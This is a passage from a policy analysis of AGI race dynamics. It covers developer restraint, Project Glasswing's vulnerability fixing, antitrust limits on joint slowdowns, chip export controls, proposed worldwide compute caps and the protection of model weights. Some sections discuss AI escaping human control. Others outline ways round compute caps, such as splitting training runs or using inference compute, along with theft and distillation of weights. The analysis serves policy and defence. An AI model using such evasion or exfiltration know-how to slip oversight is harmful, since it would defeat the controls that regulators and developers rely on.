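| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves at most 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, but that is still 18 percentage points, so restraint does seem to help. The starting risk of 75% is a scenario's assumption rather than a measurement. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Rivals don't always slow down when one company holds back, and can speed up if the prize is smaller.

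Whether companies race may depend on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each race, slow down or pause. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both to race or for both to slow down, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that range, saying that someone else will go ahead can make a race more likely.

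Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether participants chose unsafe development depended on their position in the race and what their rivals had done. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, though this analysis was exploratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials, too, might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

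Paul Christiano raised a related problem in 2016. If everyone agrees to use only systems limited enough for people to control, anyone who breaks the agreement gains an economic advantage. If unrestricted systems are much more powerful, even a few defectors could quickly overtake the honest majority. How quickly depends on the size of that advantage. If defectors start with 2% of the world's AI-run business and double in size relative to everyone else each year, they equal the rest after about five and a half years. If they double every three months, it takes 17 months. Slower growth leaves governments time to notice and respond. Christiano thought people could probably handle the situation, but that the risk of trouble was still far too high.

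### How much time can one developer buy?

If a developer withholds a system for *H* months and the nearest follower is *L* months behind, the delay is at most the smaller of the two. Holding back for two years gains only five months if a follower releases an equivalent system after five. If the leader releases its own system after two months, the delay is at most two months, even if the follower needed five.

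Withholding the system can lengthen *L* because followers can't distil its outputs, while announcing the system can shorten *L*. A follower may also hold back. For example, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published the weights later.

The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) presents the adaptation buffer as an alternative to nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology from ever reaching the wrong people. Toner considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to assume the technology will spread and use the buffer to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation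 took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains more fully what preparing involves. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. Against cyberattacks, for example, police can deter attackers, companies can fix flaws, and hospitals can keep backups so they can recover. These measures work no matter who has the model, so they become more important as the number of developers grows.

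Pilz and colleagues note that a developer may not discover a dangerous ability until its model is already widely available, which would leave no buffer. They also want governments to act early against abilities that favour attackers, since a few months of preparation may achieve little if no defence exists.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of how people use such a buffer. Anthropic offered the invited organisations up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview. These organisations had about five months from April 2026 to find and fix flaws and get the fixes to users before GLM-5.3 made similar cyber abilities available to anyone.

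They found many flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes many bugs that would help an attacker who had taken over one web page reach the rest of the browser. Older automated methods rarely catch these bugs.

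It is less clear how much of this required Mythos. Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advance was in building exploits, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was also better at judging which flaws were real, which saved defenders time. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) adds that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. Attackers could already find flaws with publicly available models, so the restriction mainly denied them an easier way to exploit those flaws.

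Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but many such repairs would have to be missing to raise that share much.

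A fix also has to reach users. Once developers publish a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days between a Firefox patch and the release that delivered it. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself, while companies typically take many weeks or months to patch their own systems. In *a year to fix security*, published just after Z.ai released a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, a software developer writing as jyn argued that the hard part that remained was deploying the fixes.

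In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm. After a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. He also described how Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

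The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. Defenders had spent five months searching for flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, but they had not yet started in April. We would expect little visible harm in September whether Glasswing had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

Figures for the whole software industry are also ambiguous. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The number of exploited flaws therefore roughly doubled.

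The five months probably did some good, mainly for large organisations that could search their own software and update it quickly. They were too short for everyone else. An AGI would have many more uses than finding flaws, and there would be no patch for some of the dangers.

### Does delay only postpone the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI doubt that even a long delay would be enough. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger imagines a public panic delaying superintelligence by five years, or even twenty. He would still very much expect a catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035. Someone would still have to work out how to make a very powerful system do what people intend, and he thinks this is too hard for ordinary research to solve in the extra time. Society would also have to do several difficult things right, and it doesn't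 reliably increase its efforts to match the size of a problem. Yudkowsky adds that he is sceptical of any political plan that needs politics to go better than it ever has.

Gan's model shows that this disagreement depends on how much people learn from safety research. In its calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%, which makes delay very valuable. If safety research taught people nothing, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and no company or regulator in the model would choose it. Gan fitted the rate of learning to a judgement in someone else's scenario, so the 64% is an assumption. The MIRI position amounts to a much lower estimate of that rate for the part of the problem that matters most.

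Nobody has measured that rate for AGI. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a delay in which developers keep improving their models internally and do little else. It is weaker if they spend the time on safety research. It is also weaker if the danger comes from people misusing the system, because defenders can make progress against misuse without solving alignment. Bensinger himself says uncertainty about society's response is one of the main reasons he has any hope. Twenty more years would also be worth a great deal to the people alive during them, even if the danger were just as great at the end.

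### What holding back costs

Holding back an AGI deprives the public of benefits such as medical cures and teaching, but only until someone else releases an equivalent system. If a follower does so in five months, the public loses at most five months of benefits. Anyone who argues that restraint is useless because others will soon follow can't also argue that it deprives the public for years. The developer may lose far more than the public does, since customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

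Restricting access also gives power to those who have it. Most small businesses had no access to Mythos Preview and had to wait for others to fix the software they used. This problem would be much more serious with an AGI. A company that withheld it from customers but kept using it for research, investment or lobbying could gain an advantage over everybody else. The company could avoid this by not using the AGI internally either, but it would be giving up much more.

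Supporters of open models see them as a counterweight to this. Outside researchers can examine a published model, and defenders can run it without a company's permission. No government can switch it off the way the United States in effect switched off Fable 5 in June. Lambert argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. But attackers get the same access, and they need to find only one flaw that a defender has missed. Openness therefore helps most where defenders can act on what they learn as quickly as attackers can.

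Publishing research openly could slow a race. If every company in Gan's model publishes its findings at once, none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard its research adds, so they slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan offers this only as a benchmark, because real publication is partial and late, and foreign rivals read it too.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organisations change will determine when its effects arrive. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want institutions reformed to provide it. Resilience has the advantage of not depending on any developer's promise.

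Resilience takes time to build, as Glasswing's unfixed flaws show, and a developer that holds back can provide some of that time. Resilience cannot replace restraint against an AGI that escapes human control or helps make a weapon that has no defence. If a dangerous use is easier to defend against than to prevent, money is better spent on defence.

### Holding back together

Several developers that hold back together can gain more time than one alone, because *L* is then the lag of the nearest developer outside the agreement. If Anthropic alone had held back in April, the next in line would have been OpenAI, which was weeks behind on some tests. If the leading American companies had all held back, it would have been a Chinese developer some months behind.

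In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Companies that arrange this among themselves risk breaking American antitrust law, which can treat an agreement between competitors to delay products or restrict output as an illegal cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

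The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, since American courts don't accept similar behaviour or opinions as sufficient proof. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Gan points out that the Justice Department already judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety tests therefore have a better chance of being allowed than an agreement on when to release products. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

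On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia made a different kind of joint commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

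The audits could still make each company more careful. In Gan's model, if they led all three companies to raise the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would race faster. Adding a binding limit on speed would lower it to 4%. A law could impose that limit without the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. But an American law, like an injunction, would not bind Chinese developers.

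## Can control of computing power keep others from following?

The US government can still constrain developers in China by limiting their supply of chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train AI models, and the government can forbid it to sell them abroad. This is the best reply to the claim that an AGI built from known methods would inevitably spread, because a rival that has read every paper still can't train the model without enough chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "GPUs are everywhere" is true of the graphics chips in gaming computers, but not of these.

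### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In their paper, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and their co-authors give four reasons why governments can control compute. One is that large AI computers are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs a building that satellites can see. Only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023.

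Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone who has seen an algorithm can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also easier to measure than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is.

Finally, very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly replace them.

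These advantages have limits. A government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what it is running. The paper compares chips to uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades with some success, but enriched uranium has far fewer uses than AI chips.

### The tools

The simplest tool is an export control, which requires a licence to sell chips to certain countries or companies. Officials can't see what a buyer will do with the chips, so they must judge by who the buyer is. The control therefore blocks harmless research as well. It also gives the target country a strong reason to make its own chips.

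Reporting rules let a government know who is training large models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies can also check the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute. Reports could alert a regulator to an AGI before its developer began using it internally, but they don't stop a training run. They would also gather companies' secrets in one office, making it a target for spies.

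A registry would record who owns each AI chip from the factory onwards, and location checks could show whether the chip was where its owner said. The chip would hold a secret key and use it to answer messages from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A chip registered in Malaysia but moved to Shenzhen could not answer a server in Malaysia that quickly.

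Chips could also enforce rules. A chip might need a digital licence that a regulator renews regularly, or it might connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Several parties could each hold a key, so that a very large training run could start only if all of them agreed.

Opinions differ on how soon such chips could be ready. Sastry and colleagues called enforcement of this kind highly speculative in 2024. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants to prevent AGI, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. He points to phones, where similar features make a stolen device useless to the thief. A chip in a hostile country would have to hold out for longer and against a more capable attacker than a stolen phone does, because a state laboratory could take it apart at leisure.

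Governments could also slow everyone down by limiting how many chips factories make. Sastry and colleagues discuss a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them as safety work caught up. Manufacturers would keep investing because they would still sell everything they made. But the officials in charge would have enormous power over a whole industry, and the paper leaves open whether anyone should have that power.

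### Two proposals for a worldwide cap

These tools would work best under an agreement that covered every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, by halting progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

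Their agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Verification would involve several steps:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections.
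2. Inspectors track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Inspectors with physical access to data centres check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over some of this work.
4. Inspectors check that the permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods.

The last step is necessary because the agreement also bans research that would make AI more capable or the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies could interview and track them.

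The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council that ran the agreement, and each could check the other independently. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't join. If a country went ahead anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting its work, possibly including sabotage or military force.

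Aguirre proposes looser limits. He would allow up to 10^27 operations in total for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, and up to 10^20 operations a second for a running system, about what 100,000 H100s do at full speed. Under an agreement led by the United States and China, each country would enforce the limits on its own territory with help from the few companies that make and operate the chips.

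| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run allowed | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations, including use |
| Oversight begins at | 10^22 operations (approval) | 10^25 operations (reporting) |
| Limit on running models | Monitoring of chip use | 10^20 operations a second |
| Enforcement | Executive Council and member states | National law and controls on the chips |

Aguirre's limit on the size of a training run is a thousand times that of Scher and colleagues. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 would all have exceeded the lower limit but not the higher one, which would also have permitted the many Claude models of 2026 that took less than 10^26 operations. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low, and he relies on strict legal liability and licensing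 to prevent one.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their plan may also have become harder to carry out since they drafted it in 2025. They warn that if an existing model can automate much of AI research, governments must control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's finding that AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that models are close to this level or have already reached it.

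### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

The amount of uranium in a bomb does not shrink by two thirds every year, but the amount of compute needed to train a given AI model may. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and methods become *r* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose an AGI needs slightly more than 10^26 operations, so governments set the limit at 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, the same AGI needs about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. After three years it needs 3.7 × 10^24, slightly less than DeepSeek used for R1. Developers could then build the AGI without exceeding the limit, though the limit would still stop the largest runs.

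The table shows how the result changes with the rates of progress discussed earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Years until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 11.4 |
| 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6.7 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 |

A low limit on computing power might stay effective longer than a high one. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones, so developers confined to small runs would miss some of that gain. But efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regulator might have little warning of another invention like that.

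Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary computers. A high-end gaming card can do roughly 2 × 10^21 operations in a year. If the number of operations needed for a task fell to a third each year, a task that needs 10^26 operations today would be within that capacity in about ten years, even if the cards got no faster. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that far, but Scher and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to want to restrict research. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

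### Ways round a cap

A limit on training compute does not cover the compute a model uses afterwards. Models that reason at length do better with more time, so a developer could train a model within the limit and then run it for much longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is an early sign their approach could weaken. Aguirre's second cap addresses this, but inspectors would have to check how fast models run as well as how developers trained them.

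Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell training from use. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at network traffic, since a data centre that serves customers constantly exchanges data with them, while one that trains models mostly reads data stored on site. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends a large part of its training producing answers, much as it does for customers.

Controls on chips are more robust here than limits on training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, so a small group with a stolen AGI could run it. But a company with 20,000 chips could run hundreds of copies and do more work than the small group could.

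A developer could also split a training run among several small sites. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored has sixteen H100 chips, which can do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year at 40% of their rated speed. Five such clusters, with chips worth about $2.5 million in total, could therefore reach the proposed ban's threshold of 10^24 operations within a year. This assumes the clusters could train one model together efficiently, which is difficult because data moves much more slowly between sites than within one. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training infeasible, but warned that better methods could change that.

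A run of 10^26 operations would need 500 such clusters, and hiding all of them would be much harder. Governments therefore face a trade-off, because a high limit soon stops covering the dangerous systems, while a low one applies to runs small enough to hide.

Chips that companies have already sold are another problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so older chips will still matter even though newer ones will soon make up most of the world's compute. Voluntary inspections would not reassure a rival government, which would suspect that other chips were hidden. A country that openly broke the agreement could also start training at once in its existing data centres. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the safe uses of AI in the meantime.

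### Could an AGI run on a home computer?

Controlling data centres would achieve little if an ordinary computer were enough to run an AGI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that one high-end gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, with 16 gigabytes of memory, could probably do it. Yudkowsky has guessed that a home computer from 1995 would be enough.

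Many higher estimates come from calculating the compute needed to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. Byrnes compares this to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. A program that did the brain's job directly might need far less compute. The brain uses only about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require much power. Language models that can hold a sensible conversation already run on ordinary laptops.

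But Byrnes's estimate is about running an AGI that somebody already knows how to build. One RTX 4090 would need about a thousand years or more to do even the training behind R1. The models that run on laptops were also trained in data centres.

The estimate also assumes a much more efficient program than anyone has written. Writing one would probably take new ideas about how the brain works, so such an AGI would not be built with existing techniques. It would be more like an AGI that depends on a single secret insight, for which chips hardly matter.

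The claim therefore gives little reason to think that anyone could train the first AGI at home, but more reason to think that many people could eventually run one, since developers keep making models smaller. Even then, the number of copies would matter. Byrnes discusses a scenario in which an AGI uses robots to build more robots, and notes that this would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it.

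### US export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In November 2023 it began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer was located elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

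In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell certain chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, had until then refused applications for these chips by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case. Conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to American customers.

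Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

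The rule measures compute in total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit is 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take a little over seven months to do the training behind Kimi K2.5. Data centres that work together count as one site, which makes it harder to get round the limit by splitting a training run among them. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, through which BIS believes chips have been reaching China.

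One gap in the controls is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s. If a company could bring a tenth of them together, it could do GPT-5's training in about three weeks.

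The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan records sending to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Many of these servers may also be ordinary ones that anyone can legally export. But those that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The researchers also rely on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check their total.

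American officials may have missed some of this trade. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because smuggled chips are expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by November. Chinese developers would have no reason to pay such prices if they could easily get all the chips they wanted. The article also reports that Nvidia had told cloud companies abroad to keep 51% of their capacity for customers outside China.

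China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the export official, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories must use older methods that yield fewer usable chips. But every restriction on American chips makes Chinese ones more attractive to buy and invest in. If China eventually makes enough of them, the United States will lose its leverage, and a worldwide cap will depend entirely on China's consent.

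### Have the controls slowed anyone down?

DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, in about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and the United States did not restrict it until October 2023. R1 is therefore poor evidence that a developer can do without good chips. The case also shows how much a gap in the rules can matter, even if officials close it a year later.

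Chinese developers seem to have much less compute than their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5, so a shortage of chips does not always mean a long lag.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the average lag of open-weight models has also changed little as the controls have changed. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without them, so the figures don't show that the controls failed. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have drawn level or moved ahead. The controls also had gaps throughout the period, so the figures are weak evidence of what strict enforcement would do.

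The controls have probably lengthened the lag, perhaps by a few months, though the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. They may also have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which others can use once published. That would partly defeat the purpose of the controls.

Controls on computing power could have more effect as AI takes over more of AI research, since that work needs chips too. The restrictions on renting will be a better test in 2027. If they work, the leading Chinese models should fall further behind in the year or so after the February deadline, unless smuggling or domestic production makes up for the lost compute.

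### Delay or prevention?

Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and methods to bring many capabilities, including dangerous ones, within reach of computers that nobody could reasonably regulate. On this view, governments that control compute can delay the spread of these capabilities but probably not prevent it. The compute reserve, one of the paper's most drastic options, would only slow progress, because people would keep the chips they already had and go on improving their methods.

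The delay could still be useful. As long as the most capable systems need very large data centres, governments can regulate the few developers that have them. Sastry and colleagues want governments to direct some of that compute towards defences during the delay.

Scher and colleagues also expect better methods to make any fixed limit on compute ineffective, so they would ban research on such methods too. If the ban worked, their cap might last for decades. But governments would then have to control ideas as well as chips, and controlling chips was attractive mainly because ideas are so hard to control.

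They also estimate how much time less complete agreements would gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is much longer than Project Glasswing had, though MIRI's researchers doubt it would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

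The export controls now in force do not delay the first developers' closest rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can buy as many chips as they can afford, so if one of them builds an AGI, another could follow within months, even if China gets no more restricted chips.

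## Can the trained model be protected from theft and copying?

Chip controls make it hard to train an AGI, but someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train one. At 2025 prices, 48 H100s cost about $1.5 million, and they might be enough to run one copy of an AGI that cost $10 billion to train. A country that couldn't get enough chips to train the model might still be able to run many copies of it. The developer would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft.

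Guarding the file of weights also does nothing to prevent distillation, which uses only the answers that the model gives its customers.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five groups by the people, time and money behind an operation. It defines a security level to match each group.

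| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
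| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

A company at one of the first four levels should be likely to stop the attackers listed for that level. The assurance at level 5 is weaker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for data centres at this level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by leading states. An AGI would presumably be a top-priority target, so level 4 would not be enough against a leading state. A state that spent $1 billion stealing a model that cost $10 billion to build would still save $9 billion.

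Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not achieve level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Some of the measures they recommend are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. Others would take longer to develop, including hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it.

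They also suggest physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second, which gives the company much longer to notice. Answering millions of customers would probably exceed the one-megabit limit, so such a limit suits a model that only employees use.

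Model weights are a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company's methods are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents and people.

### Where the companies stand

Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in the safety framework it published in February 2025. The company recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate it. These were targets, and the company did not disclose in the framework which level it had reached. Even if Google met them, a model that could fully automate AI research would still be exposed to a state that made stealing it a top priority.

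Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had put more than 100 controls in place, including limits on outgoing data. The new security standard was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This falls short of level 4 on RAND's scale.

OpenAI paused in August 2026 while many jobs waited to move to more secure systems, which suggests that its security had also fallen behind its models' abilities. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

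### Known leaks

Two of the best-known leaks came from people the developers had trusted with the weights. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

In a more recent case, in October 2026, criminals twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they stole datasets and other AI-related data. 杨 (2026) adds in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the stolen data included unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. The breach that exposed the weights began at another cloud company, where Fireworks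 kept its development machines. Protecting weights therefore depends on the security of every company that holds a copy.

None of these was a leading closed model. But a state that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### The accusations of 2026

There is much more public evidence of copying through distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated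 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

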